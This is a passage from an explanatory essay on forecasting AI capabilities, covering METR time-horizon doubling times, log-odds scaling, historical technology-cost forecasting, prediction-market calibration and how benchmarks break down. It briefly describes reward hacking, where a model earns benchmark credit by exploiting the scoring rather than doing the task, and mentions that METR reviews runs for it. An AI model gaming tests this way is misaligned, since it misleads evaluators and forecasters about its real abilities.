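| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

When a problem takes several steps, steady improvement on the steps looks like a sudden breakthrough on the whole problem. Someone who had measured performance on the steps would have predicted the breakthrough, much as OpenAI predicted performance on HumanEval by counting rare successes.

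Lourie and colleagues cite work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) in which some breakthroughs stayed "stubbornly emergent" even under finer measurement. Even where the steps improve smoothly, small errors in predicting each step compound in the final score. A forecaster who expects 90% success per step, give or take three points, has to allow for 25% to 48% success on a ten-step problem. Forecasting therefore depends in practice on whether a smooth early sign exists and whether anybody measured it in time.

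*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces an additional difficulty with multiple-choice tests to the probability that models put on wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 30%. It answers correctly if the other three options get about 23% each, but wrongly if one of them gets 40%, even though the probability of the correct option is the same. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting how the model will divide probability among the wrong options, as well as how much it will give the correct one.

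A new training method can make the fitted relationship obsolete, as Minerva's did for MATH scores. OpenAI's o1 brought a bigger change in September 2024. It was the first of the reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train these models heavily by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. This training uses computing power in a way that the GPT-4 formula doesn't cover.

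### From scores to usefulness

The link between benchmark scores and performance on real work is the weakest. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, not even the two with the highest overall benchmark results.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that companies published about their internal work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied, so forecasters can't correct for the gap by dividing by a constant.

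AI systems' usefulness can also grow faster than their scores. AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) suggests that the real-world shift in early 2026 may have been even bigger than the shift in measured time horizons. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

### Why scores belong on a log-odds scale

Forecasters who extend past scores need a scale on which steady progress looks like a straight line. Percentages don't work well, because a straight line through them eventually passes 100%. The usual remedy is to convert a score p into log-odds:

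log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The time horizon formula shows why this works. It can be rearranged so that the log-odds of success on a task equal β(log h − log t). If the horizon h doubles at regular intervals, log h rises in equal steps, and so do the log-odds on any fixed task. A benchmark mixes tasks of different difficulty, so the rule is approximate for the overall score.

Going from 2% to 4% slightly more than doubles the odds. The same step from other starting points gives:

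| From | To | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 2 |
| 10% | 18.5% | 8.5 |
| 24% | 39% | 15 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 |
| 80% | 89% | 9 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 |

Progress at a constant pace therefore looks slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again near the top. The slow start misled Todd on tests with low scores. When o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, it gained as much in log-odds as a later model would by going from 24% to 83%.

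The conversion should account for guessing. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25% on average, so a score of 40% corresponds to only 20% real success: (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25). The conversion should also account for score ceilings below 100%, which errors in the answer key can cause. Epoch AI adjusts for both in one of its indices before fitting a curve.

### How the choice of slope dominates

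Time horizons have no upper limit, so forecasters extend them directly. If the horizon is h₀ today and doubles every d months, then after T months it is:

h = h₀ × 2^(T/d)

Starting from 5 hours, roughly the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2025, the choice of d produces very different forecasts.

| Doubling time | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 16 hours | 177 hours |
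| 4 months | 40 hours | 2,560 hours |
| 3.6 months | 50 hours | 5,120 hours |

At 2,000 working hours a year, the three-year forecasts range from about a month of work to more than two and a half years. The highest forecast is 3 times the lowest after one year and 29 times the lowest after three. An error in the starting point, by contrast, changes every forecast by the same factor. If the true horizon today is 10 hours rather than 5, every figure in the table doubles.

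METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. All three have some support in the data, but starting from a time horizon of 5 hours, they lead to 18, 35 and 87 hours after a year. The choice of tasks also matters. On the older set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The revision shortened it by a fifth, mostly by lowering the results of older models and raising those of recent ones.

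Other sources of error affect the slope less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Systematic errors in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Over three years, lengthening a four-month doubling time by 10% would still cut the forecast from 2,560 hours to about 1,450. The reanalysis also couldn't test whether METR happened to time stronger programmers on the harder tasks, which could make the slope itself wrong.

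Forecasters also have to choose the shape of the curve. METR uses an exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejects an S-curve because the early part of one looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Growth may well level off eventually, but the data so far isn't enough to predict when.

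### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record at about 5 hours. Her rule of thumb, two doublings a year, gave 20 hours. She raised this to 24 because the recent pace might have been faster, and put her 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40 hours.

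Cotra withdrew the forecast on March 5, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Opus 4.6, released in February, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, though with very wide error bars. METR estimated that 19 of the software tasks in its set would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once in about six attempts, and four of them every time. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

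In the notes to the same essay, she calculates what she would have forecast in January with other doubling times. The 212 days from METR's original study gives 16.4 hours, the 118 days for the period since 2024 gives 43, and the 2025 pace of 3.5 months gives 54. She concludes that she should have extended the trend from the previous year rather than the previous seven. She also missed a month of growth by counting from the start of January, although Opus 4.5 came out on November 24.

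On the same day, she also forecast the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. She started from the top score of 154 and the recent pace of 15.5 points a year, and predicted 169. Epoch AI's trend line, with data up to September, pointed to 170. She used the recent slope for this forecast and something close to the long-run slope for the other measure, and she had to withdraw only the forecast for that other measure.

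In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a report on the update by Kinniment and colleagues, Faisal (2026) writes that by November models could finish tasks that take people about a working week, or around 40 hours. That is well above Cotra's January median and about level with her 80th percentile. Horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months.

Her March guess now looks too high, possibly because of its starting point. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in early February, a 3.5-month doubling time gives 102 hours at the end of December. Starting from Opus 4.5, the same doubling time gives about 8 hours in early February and 68 by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 may have scored above the trend through luck or measurement error. Forecasters can guard against this by extending the fitted trend line rather than starting from the latest record.

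Cotra had a separate reason to expect longer horizons than the trend predicted. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but teams routinely split up a month-long project. If AI agents can do the same, a model that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might manage much longer ones with little further improvement, and measured horizons would then grow faster than exponentially. She thought this probably wouldn't work fully, because dividing up a project well takes an understanding of the whole. The November figures do not show this faster growth.

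### Telling a new trend from noise

Cotra's advice to extrapolate from the last year's trend works when the pace of progress has really changed. Otherwise, the shorter period gives a noisier slope and a worse forecast. It is hard to tell which case applies early enough to choose the right period.

A calculation shows how long this can take. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the horizon doubles every 7 months or every 4, and that individual models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling. If a new model lands exactly on the faster line after six months, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the faster trend to only 70%. If the first new model instead came after a year and landed on that line, the probability would be 96%, because the two lines would be further apart. In practice it takes longer, because the forecaster doesn't know the exact starting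 level and has more than two slopes to consider.

Forecasters had similar trouble at the time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the first hint of faster growth in METR's data rested on just six points. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, written in August 2025, nearly a year after o1, ryan_greenblatt (2025) measured a doubling time of about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. He judged that progress was probably somewhat faster than before but not much faster, though he had earlier thought a much steeper rise quite possible.

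Epoch AI sets its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year and the best reasoning models by 14. Extending the slower, non-reasoning trend to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, but the actual record that month was 162.5.

Two lines will nearly always fit past data better than one, so a better fit is weak evidence for using two. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore tested eight types of curve by fitting each to early models, measuring its error on later ones, then adding one more observation to the fit and repeating the procedure. On three of four measures (the general index, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index), separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models were the most accurate. This result held when the researchers changed how they selected models, including in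 a check that more frequent releases weren't creating a false speed-up.

The fourth measure, from a machine learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have recently trained them for. It also had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so a real change could have gone unnoticed. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

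A known cause makes a change of trend more believable and gives some idea of how far the change will spread. Here the cause fits the dates only loosely. Epoch AI's first analysis placed the break in its index in April 2024, five months before o1 came out, and the break in METR's time horizons in October. A cause can also suggest when the faster pace will end. *METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power and could no longer expand so quickly, but growth hadn't slowed through November 2026.

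Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that claims of acceleration assume a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, and that no measure of AI capability has one. The objection is sound for gradual curves, since a different scale can straighten them. It is weaker against a sudden change of slope, which any smooth change of scale would preserve. The data can't fully distinguish gradual acceleration from a sudden change. Several smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well as Epoch AI's pair of lines, and Epoch AI doesn't claim to know the exact rate of growth.

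While the evidence is unclear, it is better to give each trend a probability than to average their slopes, because the average gives a forecast that neither trend supports. A 7-month doubling time gives a one-year forecast of about 16 hours, and a 4-month doubling time gives about 40. With even odds on each, a sensible range covers both, as Cotra's did in January. Some probability should also go to a pace that nobody has seen yet, and one may already be emerging. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, probably in large part because AI now does some of the research.

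## How accuracy falls with distance

An error in the estimated doubling time of time horizons has little effect on a forecast one year ahead, but a large effect by three years. The records for AI are too short to show how accurate forecasts are ten or twenty years ahead. Researchers have measured long-range accuracy in older technologies and in politics, where some forecasts were made 25 years ahead.

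### Costs as a random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled how technologies get cheaper. They work with the natural logarithm of cost, which turns a constant percentage fall into a straight line. In their basic model the logarithm, y, changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock:

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + shock

Here μ is the drift, and the shocks average zero with a standard deviation of s. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Its main feature is that shocks have permanent effects. If a shortage makes solar panels 10% more expensive than expected this year, the model's forecast for every later year also rises by 10%. In the more familiar model, where prices scatter around a fixed trend line, the price would return to the line.

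The forecaster estimates the drift as the average yearly change over the past m years and extends it from the latest cost. After t years, the error has two parts:

error = t × (true drift − estimated drift) + sum of t new shocks

The new shocks are independent, so their sum has variance s²t. The estimated drift is off by the average of m past shocks, which has variance s²/m. Multiplying that error by t years turns its variance into s²t²/m. Together:

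error variance = s²(t + t²/m)

With s = 0.3 and five years of data, this gives:

| Years ahead | Variance from new shocks | Variance from misjudged drift | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.02 | factor of 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | factor of 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.80 | factor of 5.2 |
| 20 | 1.80 | 7.20 | factor of 20 |

The typical error is one standard deviation, so about a third of outcomes would miss by more than this. The two parts of the error are equal when the forecast looks as far ahead as the data goes back. Beyond that, misjudged drift is the larger part, and a longer record would reduce it. But even a forecaster who knew the drift exactly would typically be off by a factor of 2.6 after ten years.

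These figures also assume that the forecaster knows s. A forecaster who has to estimate s from the same five years should expect squared errors about twice as large, relative to that estimate, because they are multiplied by (m − 1)/(m − 3).

Under this model, measuring costs more often doesn't improve the estimate of the drift. The estimate is the average yearly change, which depends only on the first and last costs in the record because the ones in between cancel out. Five years of monthly costs therefore give the same estimate as the first and last costs alone.

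### Tests on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond gathered cost records for 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy sources and foods, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. For each technology, they made forecasts from every possible past date, using the previous five yearly changes in cost to estimate the drift. This produced 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

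The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, so the shocks cancelled out less than independent shocks would. A version of the model that allows for these runs matched the errors at nearly every distance. In the worked example, doubling the variance raises the typical ten-year error from a factor of 5 to a factor of 10.

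The forecasts showed no clear bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs fell slightly more slowly than predicted, although few records were long enough to test this. Forecasts improved as Farmer and Lafond used more past data, up to the 16 years they tested. If the drift had changed often, old data would have made the forecasts worse. Some trends did break, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless.

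The method probably makes forecasts look slightly more accurate than they would have been in practice. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 improving technologies by looking at their whole records, including the years to be forecast. They left out 13 others, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster early in the record wouldn't have known to exclude it. But they report that adding or removing datasets barely changed their basic results.

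A forecast based on 33 years of solar panel prices found that the price would probably keep falling by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Trend forecasts of this kind include an estimate of their likely error, which forecasts by people often leave out.

### Long-range forecasts by people

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 political and economic experts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to the Long Now Foundation's summary, well-known pundits did no better than a "dart-throwing chimp", and ordinary people who followed the news routinely beat them. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner wrote that the experts' accuracy had declined toward chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

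Tetlock later studied questions on which long-range forecasters had a better chance. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analysed expert forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about things that rarely change, such as national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons. The experts gave probabilities of change within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts reached further ahead on the topics where expertise hadn't helped at shorter range.

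Some of the decline comes from the events being forecast rather than the forecaster's skill. Suppose a border has a 1% chance of moving each year. The chance that it moves is 5% over five years and 22% over 25. Even if a forecaster knows these probabilities exactly, their expected Brier score worsens from 0.05 at five years to 0.17 at 25, because "no change" is nearly always right over the shorter period.

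The best-known list of technology forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel judge the list in 2002, and it counted about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication as correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. A likely reason is that many of the computing forecasts needed only cheaper and faster chips, and chips improved at a steady rate throughout the period. Because "very likely" isn't a numerical probability, nobody can say exactly how overconfident Kahn and Wiener were. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016), written for Open Philanthropy, draws on Albright's work to revisit the list.

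Other reviews of technology forecasts also found that accuracy falls with distance. Fye and colleagues (2013) concluded that long-term forecasts succeeded less often than random guesses. Carie Mullins, one of the co-authors, later conducted a separate retrospective study of long-term forecasts. Muehlhauser relied heavily on that study in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) but still found that he could learn little of value from past forecasting exercises.

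Many of the old forecasts were too vague to judge. Others were precise, but the information needed to check them was missing, sometimes because an agency had stopped measuring the quantity. Few forecasters had stated how confident they were, and they often had little reason to be accurate. Most studies had no naive baseline. Muehlhauser complains that most arguments in the wider debate rest on anecdotes, which people can easily select to support either side.

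A single surprise can also affect many long-range forecasts at once, so their errors aren't independent. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, gives the example of the pandemic, which would have affected many 2015 predictions on otherwise unrelated topics. It is also unclear how well short-range skill carries over to long-range forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on early questions was unrelated to their views about 2100, but those views can't be checked for decades.

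### Experts and models on energy costs

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares probabilistic forecasts by experts and models with the actual costs of six energy technologies in 2019. The forecasts were made from various starting years. One type of model projected a trend over time, like Farmer and Lafond's. The other used Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles.

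The models' ranges contained the 2019 costs more often than the experts' ranges, and the models' medians were closer to those costs. Despite their worse record, the experts were more confident about 2030 in most cases, giving narrower ranges than the models.

Both methods nevertheless underestimated progress for almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think the probable cause was a change across the whole energy sector, caused by widespread government policies and by social and market forces. A formula fitted to earlier years couldn't predict that change. The misses may amount to one surprise rather than six. Co-author Laura Diaz Anadon similarly notes in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the study covers one period and a group of correlated technologies. The study therefore doesn't overturn Farmer and Lafond's finding of little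 bias across a wider set of technologies.

Experts may also have guessed too high to protect their reputations. Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz that they risk "getting laughed out of the room" for predicting an 80% fall in cost within ten years, although the cost of solar power had already fallen that fast. Such a fall requires a decline of only 15% a year. A formula isn't subject to this social pressure, which is one practical argument for using it as a starting point. Cheaper technology doesn't guarantee faster adoption, however. Quartz reports in the same article that the use of renewable energy had lagged behind forecasts even though costs had fallen faster than predicted.

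### A million forecasts on public platforms

A much larger body of evidence covers shorter distances. Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from Metaculus and three prediction markets (Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold). They circulated the paper as *The knowability of the future* and published it in PNAS in October 2026. The forecasts span ten years and twelve subject areas, at distances from hours to years.

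Overall, the forecasts were well calibrated, a result the economist Alex Tabarrok praises in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026). But according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language report on the study, forecasters overestimated the probability of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the probability of events involving elections.

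The finding about distance is easy to misread. NEWSru.co.il reports that forecasts were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. They became more accurate after that mainly because participants got better at separating events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The Brier score can be split into parts that show the difference:

Brier score = calibration error − separation + ō(1 − ō)

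Calculating the first two terms starts with grouping the forecasts by stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the frequency of its events. Separation is the average squared gap between that frequency and the overall frequency, ō. The last term measures how uncertain the questions are to someone who knows only ō.

Suppose 20% of the events in a set happen, and that forecasters are perfectly calibrated throughout:

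| Stage | Forecasts | Separation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% for every event | 0 | 0.16 |
| Middle | 5% for half, 35% for half | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Late | 2% for four-fifths, 92% for one-fifth | 0.13 | 0.03 |

Calibration is equally good in all three rows, though the early forecasts don't distinguish one event from another. So the study's early forecasts can be well calibrated and still be much less accurate than later ones. Their calibration does show that people on these platforms mostly recognise how little they know when an event is far off.

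Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects to calibration as a standard because it gives forecasts no credit for separating events that happen from events that don't. Using Brier scores instead, he found that prediction markets beat the comparison forecasts in almost every area. In geopolitics, for example, they beat ViEWS, Uppsala University's forecast of combat deaths. The exception was sports, where they were compared with betting market odds. Disease appears to be another exception, since Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, found markets less accurate than simple mechanical forecasts. They point out that the traders typically lack training in epidemiology.

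The overestimates on technology questions are consistent with benchmark forecasts that were mostly too low, because the two kinds of question differ. Market questions are usually about whether a particular event will happen by a deadline, so a delay for any reason produces a "no". Forecasters can therefore expect too many announced products to arrive on time while still underestimating how good the best model will be. Technology is also a much wider subject than AI. The data covers only ten years, which is too short to test forecasts as long-range as Kahn and Wiener's.

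### What carries over to AI

AI changes faster than almost anything in these records, so one might expect its forecasts to fail sooner. That depends on whether the question is about a level or a date. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies with faster falling costs also have larger yearly shocks. But a fast trend makes up for a shock of a given size sooner. Dividing the error in log cost by the yearly drift gives the approximate number of years by which a date forecast would be wrong. Their estimates for five technologies, put into the basic formula with five years of data, give these typical errors ten years ahead:

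| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | Error in cost | Error in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | 2% | factor of 1.1 | 5.5 years |
| Solar panels | 10% | factor of 2.3 | 8.2 years |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 36% | factor of 8 | 4.6 years |
| Transistors | 39% | factor of 3.7 | 2.6 years |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | factor of 94 | 5.4 years |

A ten-year forecast of the cost of DNA sequencing is almost useless for predicting the price, but it predicts when the price will reach a given level about as well as the forecast for milk does.

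Applying the same calculation to AI means extrapolating beyond the sample. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 1.19 a year in natural logarithms, while DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in the sample, moved by 0.84. Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves relating the size of yearly shocks to the pace of change, and extending them to AI's pace gives shocks of about 0.6 or 0.9. With seven years of data, a five-year forecast would then typically miss the level by a factor of 5 to 15, or the date by 1.4 to 2.3 years. Runs of good or bad years would widen both ranges. These figures are extrapolations rather than measurements, but they suggest why a forecaster could be badly wrong about what AI will do in 2031 and still have a reasonable idea of when it will reach a given level.

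The right starting point for an AI forecast also depends on whether shocks last. Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost because they assume that shocks persist. A better training method persists because later models use it too, but luck on a small set of tasks doesn't carry over. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon may have been partly luck. Frequent new models help forecasters average out luck, but they don't reduce the error from lasting shocks, for the same reason that monthly prices don't.

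For AI, the assumption most likely to fail is that drift is constant. Older data improved the cost forecasts, but extrapolating the trend since 2019 gave time horizon forecasts that were too low for 2026. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four adds about 0.9 to the yearly drift, which is as large as the bigger of the two estimated shocks. This error recurs every year while the new pace lasts, and a longer record of the old pace can't correct it.

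Still, some exponential trends have lasted for decades. Solar panel prices fell by about 10% a year on average from 1980 to 2013, though they strayed well away from the trend in the early 2000s. Computer hardware also kept improving rapidly. But Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computers improved faster than exponentially over longer spans, and they suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for 50 years or less.

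Electricity costs are easier to compare over time than most measures of AI, because a kilowatt-hour in 1980 is the same product as one in 2013. Television prices are harder to compare, because the sets improved while the data recorded only their price. Farmer and Lafond expect that better units would make forecasts for products like televisions more accurate. Nearly everything AI forecasters measure has the same problem, because the tasks, the tools that models may use and the meaning of a high score all change before the forecast can be checked.

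## When benchmarks stop measuring what was forecast

A correct forecast about AI can score badly, or go unscored, if the benchmark breaks down before the forecast can be checked. METR's time horizon, the measure many of the best-known forecasts depend on, began to break down in 2026.

### Running out of hard tasks

When an ordinary benchmark saturates, scores stop rising. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces this on MMLU. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, but scores rose only to 88.7% and then 90.2% over the next two years. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. A forecast of 95% would have been wrong because of these errors, however good the models became.

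A time horizon has no maximum, so it saturates differently. The estimates keep rising but become extremely uncertain. The reason lies in how METR calculates them:

1. Skilled contractors attempt each task, typically about four times in all, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR lacked valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead.
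2. The AI model attempts each task six times, within limits on time and tokens. A program marks each attempt as a success or failure. Staff then check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model earns credit by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task.
3. METR fits its success curve, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar ones, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.
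4. To get a confidence interval, METR repeats the fit on random resamples of the task families, tasks and attempts.

The crossing point is clear when a model solves most of the short tasks and fails most of the long ones. It becomes unclear when few failures are left. Suppose the longest tasks in a set are ten that each take people 16 hours, and that the 80% horizon is always a fifth of the 50% horizon. Judging by those ten tasks alone, the estimates would be:

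| Tasks solved | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 10 hours |
| 5 of 10 | 16 hours |
| 6 of 10 | 26 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 43 hours |
| 8 of 10 | 80 hours |
| 9 of 10 | 205 hours |
| 10 of 10 | no upper limit |

METR's fit uses all 228 tasks, which steadies it, but it has the same weakness at the top. Claude Opus 4.6 solved most of the longest tasks at least once, and the interval around its 12-hour horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate, which he remembered as 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20. (METR corrected a mistake in its fitting in March 2026, which probably explains the lower figure.)

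In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year had been 24 hours, so METR couldn't have reliably checked it with those tasks.

In January 2026, METR narrowed Claude Opus 4.5's interval by increasing the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper end fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks. It pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that a single human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part.

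Inaccurate estimates of how long tasks take humans also affect the result. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

### The November 2026 update

METR responded with a new set of tasks, published by Kinniment and colleagues on November 20, that includes much longer and more open-ended ones. The exponential trend continued on the longer tasks, with the doubling time of about 3.6 months and the horizon of about a working week mentioned earlier.

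Results were weaker where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier it rated models "clearly below the bar".

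Experts' verbal grades are informative about AI, but they're hard to extrapolate. A move from one grade to the next has no doubling time, and each new data point takes an expert's time, and experts may disagree. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

The clearest trends are therefore in skills that a program can check. A forecaster who extrapolates the time-horizon trend is relying on one of the more favourable of these.

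### Hours and difficulty

In METR's formula, each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from the models' successes and failures, and fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time.

The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon therefore perform about equally well on tasks of every length, although METR's chart puts almost two doublings between them. To check that they weren't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian predicted success on task families left out of the fit. Their curve did better than the straight line on all 12 scores.

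This doesn't undermine the trend itself. They also estimated the models' abilities without converting them to hours, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart seems to track ability at software tasks well, though its labels in hours are less dependable.

The labels matter more as forecasts move beyond the tasks that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, the longest of which take people about 30 hours. Their curve can't show how much harder a 300-hour task is for AI than a 30-hour one, so anyone who forecasts a 300-hour horizon is also guessing at that difference. If the longer task is only slightly harder, a small improvement could raise the horizon tenfold. Cotra argues that agents might divide up long projects, which would have this effect. If the longer task is much harder, the horizon could stall while models keep improving.

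In other kinds of work, too, the time a task takes people isn't always a useful scale for measuring AI capabilities. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that it correlated little with AI success on video-understanding tasks, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similar result across a broad range of workplace tasks.

### Trouble with resolution

A benchmark can also change or disappear for reasons that have little to do with AI progress. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that the level for persuasion would rise from medium to high during 2025. In April, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risks, so the question has no answer.

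The survey's three other questions of this kind all resolved "yes". The median respondent had put the probability of "yes" at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Even on these questions, respondents had to predict both what OpenAI's products could do and how the company would rate them. Some expected it to understate the risks.

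The survey's median forecast for RE-Bench was 1.1, close to the reported result of 1.13, but that result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks. If Gemini had averaged less than 1.025 on the other two, its full score would have been below 1.1 and the forecast slightly too high. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have scored higher than Gemini, which would make the forecast too low. On OSWorld, Epoch AI first gave the result as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%, which raised the median forecast's error from about 6 points to about 13.

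Ambiguous wording adds to such problems. The revenue question had an outdated baseline, and some respondents may have misread "annualised revenue", which means revenue from a recent period scaled up to a full year, as total revenue for 2025. Of the 33 who explained their reasoning, nine clearly used the annualised figure and two the 2025 total. The other 22 explanations were too vague to show which figure was used.

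Flawed tasks can make a forecast score unattainable. Separate analyses suggest that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified have errors. All the models that Epoch AI has run on the benchmark have together solved 87% of the problems. The median respondent forecast that a single model would solve 88%.

METR's revision of its tasks in January 2026 shows how much test conditions can affect results. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, often because the instructions were confusing, the scoring contained errors or reward hacking was easy. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. A three-hour forecast for GPT-5 would have been too high before the revision and too low after it. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, which made little difference overall, although GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher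 with the old software.

Cotra made her time horizon forecast two weeks before that revision, and METR changed the tasks again in November. Whoever grades such a forecast has to decide which version counts. METR also has too few staff to test every model, and by August 2026 it had published no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. The answer to a question about "the longest horizon METR reports" therefore depends partly on which models it has time to test.

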